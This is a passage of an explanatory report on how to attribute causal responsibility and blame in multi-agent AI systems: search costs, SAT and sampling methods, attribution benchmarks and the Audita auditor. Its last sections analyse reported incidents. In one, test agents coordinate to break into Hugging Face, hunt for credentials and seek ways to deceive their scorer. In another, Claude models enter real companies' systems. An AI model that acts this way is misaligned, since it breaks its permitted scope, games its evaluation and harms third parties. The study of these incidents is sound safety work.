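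To compute an agent's degree of blame, the investigator needs its degree of responsibility in every situation it considered possible. The questions are the same kinds as before, but none depends on the answer to another, so a computer could answer them all at the same time. The number of situations can still be a problem, because a reviewer who is unsure about ten separate yes-or-no facts has 1,024 situations to consider.

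### Counting replays for a 40-step trace

Suppose a trace has 40 steps and the investigator has no equations and can only replay the run. Each candidate step has 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, possible witness sets among the other steps. If a witness set can contain at most two steps, the number falls to 1 + 39 + 741 = 781 per candidate, or 31,240 for all 40 candidates. Because agents vary from run to run, the investigator replays each intervention 20 times.

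| Search | Interventions | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 40 | 800 |
| Each step, with up to two others frozen | 31,240 | 624,800 |
| Each step, with up to two later steps frozen | 10,700 | 214,000 |
| Each pair of steps, with up to two others frozen | 578,760 | 11,575,200 |
| Each step, with any set of others frozen | about 22 trillion | about 440 trillion |

If a replay takes a minute and the investigator runs one at a time, testing each step alone takes about 13 hours. Allowing up to two frozen steps raises that to 434 days. The third row takes less time because a replay already leaves everything before the changed step as it was. The fourth row matters under the modified definition, because two executors that delete a database table at the same moment are a cause only as a pair.

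Even 20 replays give only a rough estimate of the chance of the harm after an intervention. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. An investigator who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test could expect up to about 1,560 false alarms in 31,240 tests.

Limiting the witness set to two steps can also clear the agent that did the damage. Suppose executor 1's call removes the customer table, and executors 2, 3 and 4 make the same call too late. Without executor 1's call, executor 2's would have removed the table. If the investigator freezes the fact that executor 2's call removed nothing, executor 3's call removes the table instead. If that call's result is frozen too, executor 4's call removes it. The loss depends on executor 1 only when the results of all three late calls are frozen, so a search limited to two steps never identifies executor 1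 as a cause.

A search for joint causes with the same limit does worse, because it would implicate three agents whose calls had no effect. Changing the calls of executors 1 and 2 together, while freezing the other two late calls as ineffective, saves the records. The search would report these two executors as a joint cause because it missed the proof that executor 1 was a cause by itself. It would also report executor 1 as a joint cause with executor 3, and with executor 4, for the same reason.

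The limit can miss causes that have a high degree of responsibility under the original count. A single-variable cause that needs three frozen variables has a degree of at most 1/4 under the modified count, but executor 1's degree under the original count is still 1.

### Using a SAT solver

Although SAT is NP-complete, engineers have spent decades writing programs that solve many large cases of it quickly. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, use these programs to check causes under the modified definition. They put every possible witness set into one formula, which requires that

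- the outcome does not happen
- the outside factors have their actual values
- each variable in the candidate cause has the opposite of its actual value
- every other variable either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

In the late delete call example, suppose the candidate cause is executor 1's call. The formula then requires H = 0 and D1 = 0. A solver can satisfy the rest with T1 = 0, D2 = 1 and T2 = 0. The equation for T2 would give 1, so T2 must be the frozen variable, and executor 1's call is a cause. If a candidate contains several events, a second formula checks that no smaller subset of them would be enough.

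Ibrahim and colleagues tested 12 models on a computer with 8 GB of memory. One model, from an industrial partner, had 36 variables and described how an insider could steal a security key. For several questions about this model, a brute-force search either found no answer within five minutes or used too much memory, while the SAT method answered each in less than 1.5 milliseconds.

The largest model tested had 4,103 variables. The basic method took between 4 and 8 seconds, and a faster version that checks the conditions together took just under 4. Computing a degree of responsibility takes longer because it requires the smallest witness set, and the first one the solver returns may be larger than necessary. Finding the smallest took between 15 and 19 seconds and up to 5 GB of memory.

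This method applies the definition exactly, so it loses no accuracy. For a 40-variable model, checking every step and every pair of steps would take 820 checks, or about a second if each took a millisecond. The method requires binary variables and a complete set of equations without feedback. The largest models tested were mostly artificial binary trees, so the method may not be as fast on other models of that size.

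### Searching a tree of alternative actions

An agent usually has more than two possible actions, and a sequence of decisions can be too long to search completely. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) adapts Monte Carlo tree search to look for causes in such sequences with limited computation. This method, best known from game-playing programs, explores many branches at random and returns more often to the promising ones.

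Each branch represents a set of changes to what the agents did. The search picks a time, an agent and an alternative action, and then either stops or adds another change. If a set of changes would have prevented the outcome, the search skips any larger set that contains it, because that set can't be minimal. It also favours branches that would give an agent a high degree of responsibility.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on games of Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades that a team of two agents had lost. They used a definition of causation that accounts for what each agent knew, and allowed at most four actions in a cause and its witness set combined. They measured computation in simulated game steps.

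| Game, with ten cards per player | Steps for a complete search | Most steps the tree search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | over 10 billion | 420,000 |
| Spades | over 6.2 billion | 350,000 |

Within those limits, the method found the exact degrees of responsibility in every run. In the largest Goofspiel games, a complete search required too much computation, so the results were compared with known minimum values for the degrees, which the method reached in 96% of runs.

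In a real case, however, nobody would know when the method had succeeded, because a set of changes that prevents the outcome may contain a smaller set that the program has not tried yet. Finding that smaller set could change the degrees of responsibility, so an investigator who stops early has an estimate with no stated margin of error.

All these results assume the random draws are known. When they were not, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sampled ten possible sets of draws for each game and averaged the degrees. The largest error for either agent was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that even unlimited computation can't remove this error if the record contains too little information about the draws.

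### Averaging over witness sets

The other approach measures how many witness sets work instead of searching for one that does. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score called Probabilistic Causal Impact. The paper introduces the score with the example of a bank that checks men's credit and rejects all other applicants without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause of the rejection, but her gender becomes one if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check.

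To compute the score, a program repeatedly picks some possible causes to change and some other variables to hold at their actual values. It runs the model twice with the same random draws, once with those causes at their actual values and once with them changed. A cause scores when the outcome occurs in the first run but not the second. Its final score is the average over many trials.

In a simple version for the late delete call, the program changes one executor's call at a time and holds a random selection of T1 and T2 fixed, with all four selections equally likely. Changing executor 1's call saves the records only if T2 is held and T1 is not, so its score is 1/4. Changing executor 2's call never saves them, so its score is 0.

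With ten late calls instead of one, executor 1's score falls to 1/2,048, because the program must hold all ten late results fixed and leave T1 free. A few hundred trials would probably not include that selection. The program can find it more often by holding nearly everything fixed. If it leaves between zero and four results free, with each number equally likely, the right selection comes up once in 55 trials on average. Executor 1 did the same thing in every version of this case, so its score depends on the sampling scheme and the number of late calls as well as on its role.

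Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. This result applies to the exact average, but a program that samples can miss a rare witness set. They note that, in the worst case, finding such a set by sampling takes as much computation as a complete search.

A positive score doesn't always identify a cause either. In a probabilistic version of the bank example, Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Her credit gets a score partly because the program sometimes changes both together. With no variables held fixed, her credit would have scored higher than her gender, 0.240 to 0.210.

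The paper's main scaling test joins many copies of the rock-throwing story and asks the program to choose the responsible thrower in each. With a one-hour limit, a complete search ran out of time at 17 variables, while the sampling method reached between 73 and 145, depending on its settings. According to the paper's overview, the sampling method chose correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables, compared with 50% for guessing. The appendix puts that limit at 73 to 89 variables.

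The test also suits the method because each copy has exactly one responsible thrower, and if a witness set works, so does any larger one. The comparison was with a brute-force search, so it doesn't show that sampling is better than a SAT solver, which can check a candidate exactly in much larger binary models. Sampling is more useful where a SAT solver can't be applied directly, such as in models with chance or continuous quantities. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran the sampling method on a property-valuation model trained on millions of data points, but nobody knows the correct answer for that model.

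### The limit measured for Audita

Du and Chen measured how long an exact search for causes takes in their auditing system, Audita. Audita first discards messages that no recorded chain of citations connects to the harm, and commands whose effects never reached it. It then tries every combination of the remaining candidates under the modified definition. Computing time doubled with each added candidate, and Audita could handle at most about eight candidates within one second.

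An investigation can take longer than a second, but extra time doesn't help much. If the doubling continued, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour and 40 would take about 136 years. Du and Chen found that the answers stayed exact at every size they tested, so the limit is computing time, not accuracy. Audita's usefulness for a long trace therefore depends on how many candidates remain after the first two steps.

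### Getting the equations

The times for Audita and the SAT solver cover only the search of an existing causal model. In a pipeline of language-model agents, finding out what a step would have done with a different input takes another call to the language model, so working out the equations can take longer than the search.

Suppose each of the 40 steps depends on three yes-or-no facts from earlier steps, so each has eight possible inputs. Testing every input 20 times takes 40 × 8 × 20 = 6,400 model calls, after which a SAT solver can search all the witness sets in about a second. This takes far less computation than 624,800 replays, each of which may involve dozens of calls. If the investigator can reuse the original random draws, one call per input is enough, or 320 in total.

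The saving depends on each agent receiving little information. If the last agent reads the whole history, it could have up to 2³⁹ different inputs, even if every earlier step had only two possible results. Because agents write text, someone also has to decide which differences in wording count as different results. Without the original random draws, the calls give probabilities, and an investigator who turns these into yes-or-no equations loses some of what happened in the actual run.

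Audita avoids most of these calls by building its equations from the record, using the messages each agent cited and the known effects of commands. It searches this model for causes and replays only the ones it finds. A replay matches the original exactly only if it runs alone on a server, so an investigator can't save time by running many replays on one machine. The replays protect against false accusations, because Audita drops any cause that fails its test, but they can't reveal a cause that is missing from the model, because Audita never replays it.

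## How well do attribution methods perform on agent traces?

Researchers test attribution methods on failed traces in which experts have already labelled the agent and step at fault. A method's accuracy is the share of traces on which it agrees with the experts. The scores therefore depend on the experts' labelling rule as well as the method.

### What the benchmarks count as correct

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, the label marks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* later adopted the same rule.

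When Zhang and colleagues describe correcting an error, they assume that the later steps adjust so that they are correct too. After an intervention on a structural model, the later steps still follow their equations, mistakes included. Suppose two executors, each acting on its own initiative, delete the same table one after the other. If we correct only the first, the second still deletes the table, so the first is not a but-for cause. If we also assume that the second would have acted correctly, correcting the first saves the table, and the first gets the label. Most people would give the same answer, but the rule reaches it by removing the second executor's independent error.

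TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, labels the point where failure became inevitable, so a verifier that misses a mistake it was meant to catch gets the label. Shah's rule in *Causal Agent Replay* selects the last step where resampling could still have prevented the failure.

These three rules give different results when the deletion story changes slightly. The table below omits the manager and keeps the earlier assumption that the reviewer passes a bad list 20% of the time.

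| Rule | Original story | Reviewer has no duty to check whether tables are in use | Executor asks a human first in one run out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Lookup | Lookup | Lookup |
| Point where failure became inevitable | Reviewer | Lookup | Reviewer |
| Latest step that still matters | Reviewer | Reviewer | Executor |

In the middle case, nobody had the job of catching the lookup's mistake, so TraceElephant's label moves back to the lookup. In the last case, resampling the executor's step slightly lowers the chance of the loss, so with enough replays the executor is responsible under Shah's rule. The three rules then assign the same loss to three different parts of the pipeline. Who&When's labels apply to agents, and the lookup is a tool, so the experts would also have to decide whether the planner made a mistake by trusting the lookup.

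Even with a fixed rule, people find these labels hard to assign. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the Who&When logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. For TraceElephant's 220 failed traces, the annotators' independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A method marked wrong on a step may therefore have chosen the same step that one of the annotators first chose.

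Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single correct label. According to *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026), the case for another benchmark, MP-Bench, is that a multi-agent failure often has several plausible attributions, and that one looks uniquely correct only because of how benchmarks are designed. The deletion example, which has five but-for causes, supports this view.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) keeps a single label but allows for joint errors. If no single correction would have saved the run, it labels the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. This doesn't help when two executors independently delete the same table at the same moment, because correcting either one alone would not reduce the loss.

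### Scores on labelled traces

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to find the decisive error. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so in 2025 GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step.

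Scores on Who&When were much higher in 2026. The table gives percentages for the benchmark's two parts: short logs from automatically assembled teams, averaging about 9 steps, and long logs from a hand-built system, averaging about 29.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
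| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (2026) | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Opus 5, prompted directly (2026) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* has a language model divide the log into subtasks, describe what each should have achieved, and record which steps used which earlier results. The method then works backwards from the failed subtasks to determine whether each bad result began at that step or came from an earlier one. It assigns no responsibility to errors that the agents later corrected. It never reruns the pipeline, so its counterfactuals are a language model's judgements about the log. Wang and colleagues also build a graph and have a model predict the effect of corrections. They report step accuracy gains of up to 8.27%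 over earlier methods on Who&When. However, their test corrects every step up to a given point, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single step.

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models with a plain prompt. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. These rows are not strictly comparable with the others, and a single long log changes a score by 3.6 points. Still, a strong model with a plain prompt seems to do about as well as a method built for the task. Both find the labelled step about half the time in short logs and about a third of the time in long ones. That may be good enough to tell an engineer where to look first, but it is a poor basis for deciding who pays for a loss.

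Better records also help. The Who&When logs show what the agents produced but not what they received, and TraceElephant found that in at least 21% of these cases developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. On the paper's own benchmark, an agent that could search the complete trace found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the descriptions of the system. Letting it rerun the system from chosen steps raised its accuracy to 33.3% for the step at fault, but only from 65.9% to 66.7% for the agent at fault. These gains may be small partly because the labels depend on whose job it was to catch a mistake, which a replay can't reveal.

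### Do models know more than they report?

Zheng and colleagues also examined why smaller models do so badly at this task. They trained linear probes on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, here to recognise the labelled step. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best prompt produced the right answer only 14.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

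They then tried to make the model use this information. Some of its attention heads, the components that select which earlier text the model draws on, tended to focus on the failing step. Others mostly determined the model's written answer. Passing the step selected by the first group to the second raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers on short logs to 30.2%.

The probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so they may partly reflect patterns in the labels, such as where in a log decisive errors tend to fall. This explanation is plausible because even the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.5% on short logs. The experiment also leaves out the closed models that scored highest.

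### Testing a cause by repairing it

*CausalFlow* tests a step by correcting it. Its main measure is how many failures it can repair, and it isn't designed to match expert labels. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across tasks in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing.

Two features of the method make a successful repair weaker evidence about the cause. First, for the search and browsing tasks, a language model predicted how the corrected run would have ended. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of these two benchmarks, the precision of those predictions was 91% and 86%. Second, the prompts for proposing corrections contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The full method repaired only 21.9% of the failures on the search questions, and removing the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points.

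On the programming tasks, having the model criticise and revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying a faulty step, while *CausalFlow* repaired 41.2%. *CausalFlow*'s corrections were smaller, which makes them easier to learn from. But a successful correction shows only that changing the step could have saved the run, as the executor could have saved the records in the deletion story, and not that anything was wrong with the original step.

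Methods that change one thing at a time also miss overdetermined causes. Sharma measured this by planting known faults in a simulation of agents handling payment problems while messages between financial systems arrived late, twice or not at all. In 70 episodes, two faults were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause in these episodes, but searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss always did. Such a set resembles a joint cause under the modified definition when no other variable needs to be frozen.

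Faulty messages caused the loss in 365 of Sharma's 545 episodes. A method that considered only the agent's actions blamed the agent in all 365, because its model had no variable for the messages, and attributed $114,383.40 in losses to it. In the deletion story, a method limited to agents could not select the lookup tool and would have to select the planner or a later agent. Sharma tested fixed programs, which made every replay exact, so the figures provide little evidence of how often such mistakes would occur with language models.

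### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, applies the modified definition and a degree of responsibility directly to traces. Every message in its record lists the earlier messages its sender acted on and states the change it is meant to cause. Before looking for causes, Audita keeps only the commands for which the record confirms that the intended change happened and that an unbroken chain of such changes led to the harm. In the case of the late delete call, the record would show that the customer table was already gone when executor 2's call arrived, so Audita would discard the call without testing what would have happened in its absence.

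Audita then searches the remaining candidates for minimal causes and grades each one by the modified count of responsibility described earlier. Each participant gets the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its messages, so two executors that delete a table at the same moment get 1/2 each. If a participant had a duty to send a message and didn't, Audita gives the omission its own variable, so a silent reviewer can also be a cause.

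The last step is a duty test. Du and Chen define a duty as a rule that a program can check using only a participant's own messages, omissions and inputs. In their mathematics pipeline, for example, a solver must give the answer that its working leads to, and the aggregator must combine the solvers' answers in the declared way. Audita classifies a participant as culpable only if the participant broke a duty and its degree is above zero.

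Suppose the reviewer in the deletion story received the query log and had a duty to reject any list containing a recently used table. The manager, planner, reviewer and executor would all have degree 1. If the others had broken no duty, only the reviewer would be culpable, and Audita would flag the planner and executor as conduits.

Audita's test cannot catch honest errors, because a solver that reasons consistently but reaches a wrong answer has broken no duty. Du and Chen prove that when compliant participants can make such errors, no duty test of this kind can both clear everyone who complied and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm. To catch every harmful error, the auditor would have to know the right answers.

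### Audita on planted causes

Du and Chen built a benchmark called CulpaBench, which simulates accidents in a facility run by robots. Its main cases have five structures:

- Redundancy: two commands were each enough to cause the accident.
- Inert twin: the messages are the same as in the redundancy case, but a lock stopped the second command from taking effect.
- Preemption: something halted a dangerous command, and a later command caused the accident.
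- Omission: a supervisor failed to send a required halt.
- Delegation chain: one participant introduced an error and the others passed it on.

The table shows each method's error, which measures how far its responsibility scores differ from the reference answer. A perfect score is 0.

| Method | Redundancy | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission | Delegation chain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
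| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Language model, whole log | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One step at a time | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Shapley value | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first two columns show why recording effects matters. A method that reads only the messages must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. The language model was almost perfect in the inert twin case but wrong in the redundancy case.

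Du and Chen calculated the reference answers from the same theory of responsibility and the same duties that Audita uses, but with separate code. Audita's error of 0 therefore shows that it correctly calculates what they designed it to calculate, but it doesn't establish whether the modified definition is right.

The tests also leave out the part of the definition that deals with preemption. In all the planted cases, once Audita has discarded the commands that had no effect, adding a command or an omission can only make the harm more likely. Du and Chen prove that in such models, freezing other variables is never needed to identify a cause. Removing a command can only weaken the other causes of harm, and freezing those causes keeps them at full strength, so if the harm disappears with something frozen, it would also disappear with nothing frozen. Every witness set is therefore empty, and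 the tests never use the freezing that identifies executor 1 as the cause in the late delete call.

The planted preemption case is also easier than the late delete call. In the planted case, a halt had already stopped the first command, which would have stayed harmless even without the later one. The later command is therefore an ordinary but-for cause, so testing one step at a time also gives an error of 0. In the late delete call, executor 2's call would have destroyed the table if executor 1 had not acted. Audita would discard executor 2's call as ineffective, then test executor 1's call by rerunning events without it. If that rerun included executor 2's call, the table would be lost anyway, and Audita would wrongly rule out executor 1 as a cause.

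Much of Audita's accuracy depends on the duty test. Without it, Audita's average error is 0.37, higher than that of a language model that just reads the log. In the omission case, for instance, the silent supervisor and the participant whose robot was moving are both but-for causes of the accident, and only the duty test distinguishes them.

The results on 300 simulated accidents that nobody caused depend less on the choice of duties. Audita blamed no one, while the language models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In the 74 accidents mentioned earlier, a participant failed to send a required halt. Unless the prompt listed that participant as a candidate, the language models blamed an innocent one in 67% to 100% of runs.

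The benchmark may overstate how often investigators will need to deal with redundancy. Du and Chen based its structures on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents involved redundancy. Whenever several failures contributed to an accident, all of them were necessary. Du and Chen took the redundancy case from legal and philosophical writing instead.

### Audita on live pipelines

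Du and Chen also tested Audita on the mathematics pipeline, using 145 failures from three sets of runs. They injected faults into the pipeline, but the agents were real language models.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model, whole log | 0.589 |
| One step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
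| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

Without the duty test, Audita had the same error, 0.408, as a method that changes one step at a time. This is probably because a solver and the aggregator were both but-for causes in nearly all of these failures, and the simpler method can find such causes too. On these runs, the whole improvement came from the duty test, and the search for joint causes and the graded responsibility brought no measurable benefit.

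That improvement is hard to interpret because the reference answers use the same duties, so Audita scores higher partly because it has the standard Du and Chen use to judge it. This also explains why access to the right answers didn't help. With that access, Audita blames solvers for honest errors, which the reference answers excuse.

The duties are open to dispute, and changing them reversed the finding of culpability in most incidents, as reported earlier. Two companies could agree on every causal fact about a failure and still get opposite verdicts from Audita if their contracts assigned different duties. Du and Chen accept this and argue that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

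Audita's lead also depends on the models involved. When the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model tested, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 compared with 0.111). The language model judge in the table was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024. Newer models do much better on Who&When, so a current judge would probably narrow the gap.

Du and Chen also tried a reduced version of Audita on the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun and contain no signed statements of effects. This version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%. The same language model, prompted in the three standard ways, scored between 41.3% and 51.1% for the agent and between 25.5% and 33.7% for the step. An investigator with only an ordinary log would gain little or nothing from using Audita instead of prompting a language model.

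## What can be established after a real incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far more than an ordinary log, and it let them reconstruct most of what happened. They couldn't test what would have happened under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

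### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them separate. But they all fetched software from the same repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents came into contact this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

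Many of the tasks (30–40%, by one estimate) were unintentionally impossible. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any transcript check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

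Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour but don't apply a theory of causation to it, so the verdicts below are this report's analysis of their findings. For these verdicts, the outcome is the loss of private data from Hugging Face's systems.

### One attacker among 700

If one ordinary participant had stayed out, the others would almost certainly have taken the data anyway, so the outcome was overdetermined and that participant's involvement is not a but-for cause. Suppose the participants were interchangeable and any 100 of the 700 could have carried out the attack. Then 601 would have had to stay out to prevent it. Under the modified definition, any 601 participants form a joint cause, and each participant has a degree of responsibility of 1/601.

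The real participants were not interchangeable. One of them found working credentials on the internet on 10 July, and early the next day it found the first way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Other agents had been looking for credentials too. If one of them would have found the same credentials an hour later, the agent that found them first is not a but-for cause. It is still a cause under the modified definition, because an investigator can hold fixed the fact that no other agent found any. The investigation didn't establish how many agents each stage required or which of their actions had an effect, and an investigator would need to know both to assign a degree of responsibility to the remaining participants.

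The evidence about blame is better because the transcripts contain the agents' reasoning. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning comes close to an excuse under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, because an agent that expects hundreds of others to go ahead thinks its own choice will hardly change the outcome. Beckers's account does not excuse an agent that could have avoided being one of the causes, as at least one agent did by refusing to take part.

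On Friedenberg and Halpern's account, a group is less blameworthy when coordination would have been difficult. These agents could coordinate easily because they had conventions for putting work on hold and for vetoing proposals. One agent vetoed an email to the owner of a dataset because it would have been an attempt to manipulate a person. They could have used the same conventions to call off the attack. If agents can deserve blame at all, these would deserve far more of it as a group than as individuals.

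### The agent that gave out the work

While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this agent. It also divided up the search for ways to deceive the scorer, and that search led to the attack. An investigator looking for a ringleader would probably start with this agent.

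But this agent was not a primary coordinator of the attack itself. Another agent had prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and others directed the break-in. Once the attack had started, the coordinator asked some participants to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the tests. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to drop the matter. The assignment apparently did not contribute to the data loss.

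The coordinator's earlier assignments may have helped cause the attack, depending on what the other agents would have done without them. Many of those agents were already pursuing the same projects when the coordinator arrived. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. These figures come from an AI classifier, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. The figures suggest that most participants would have had a reason to join without the coordinator, but not that the agents would have reached Hugging Face without the work it had organised.

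### A message board that replaced another

A different agent had opened the main message board on the evening of 8 July to ask for ideas about its impossible task. It didn't know that other agents had been using another board for about five hours.

Let B be 1 if the agent opens the main board, E be 1 if the earlier board exists, and U be 1 if the agents organise themselves on the earlier board instead. Suppose the agents would have used the earlier board if the main one had not been opened. Then U = E and not B, and large-scale coordination is C = B or U, which is the same form as the equations for the fallback agent that never had to act. Opening the main board is not a but-for cause of the coordination, because the agents would have coordinated anyway. It is a cause under the modified definition, because if U is held at its actual value of 0, there is no coordination without the main board.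 If the agents would instead have ignored the earlier board, opening the main one is a but-for cause, and therefore also a cause under the modified definition. An investigator who doesn't know whether the agents would have used the earlier board can still conclude that opening the main one was a cause under the modified definition, but not whether it was a but-for cause.

The same equations fit the router whose choice made no difference. Someone could reasonably say that the new board only moved a conversation elsewhere. A normality ranking would favour this view, because agents of this kind had been improvising message boards since at least May, and it would have been odd for them to ignore one that worked. Only a rerun without the new board could show whether they would have used the earlier one as much.

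On 9 July the same agent did something more closely connected to the harm when it noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and raised it on the board, which seems to have started the search for credentials. An investigator should give this request its own variable. An agent that posts a plea for help has little reason to expect an attack on another company three days later, but one that looks for somebody's credentials to open a restricted dataset has much more.

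### The people who set the tests

The role of the people responsible for the tests is easier to establish. If OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other, the agents could not have pooled their discoveries. The shared repository also gave them access to the internet, which they needed to reach Hugging Face. On these facts, OpenAI's failure to isolate the agents is a but-for cause of the attack, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

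The impossible tasks are probably a but-for cause too, though this is less certain because agents with solvable tasks might also have found the board and looked for shortcuts. To find out, OpenAI would have to rerun the same model on solvable tasks only.

A research paper may be another but-for cause. The agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would check their transcripts. If they had known that OpenAI's version had no such check, they could have submitted their flags and stopped. Few people would blame the researchers for describing their own test.

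Whether anyone at OpenAI deserves blame depends on what they knew when they started the tests. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the repository and were leaving messages in it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, erasing the messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues don't say how much the people who approved it knew about the messages. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation, so they had no mandate to look for the facts that matter most in judging the company.

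### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic had more freedom to experiment when it investigated its own models. On 30 July 2026, it reported that it had found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. The incidents involved seven runs and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

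In each case, the model's task was to find a flag in the systems of an invented company. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. It stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model with access. In a later assessment, updated on 10 September, Anthropic calls this error the proximate cause and says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

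To test what else mattered, the company's researchers restarted three of the recorded runs from chosen steps, edited what the model could see, and counted how often it continued.

| Model | Change | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | No clear effect; at one step, about 45% still acted outside the test |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the server was on the public internet | 0% continued by the original route |
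| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits just before the next step | 90% stopped, compared with 0% without it |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three steps earlier | 40% stopped |
| Internal research model | None | 5.5% stopped |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | 0% stopped |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning made to begin with a statement that the target was real | 100% stopped |
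| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted against the real company |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% acted against it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% acted against it, nearly all by only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% acted against it |

The models responded to different information. Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour when told that it had no permission, but not when given more evidence that the company was real, because it had already recognised this. Mythos 5 continued despite strong hints that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous or somebody had just reminded it of the limits.

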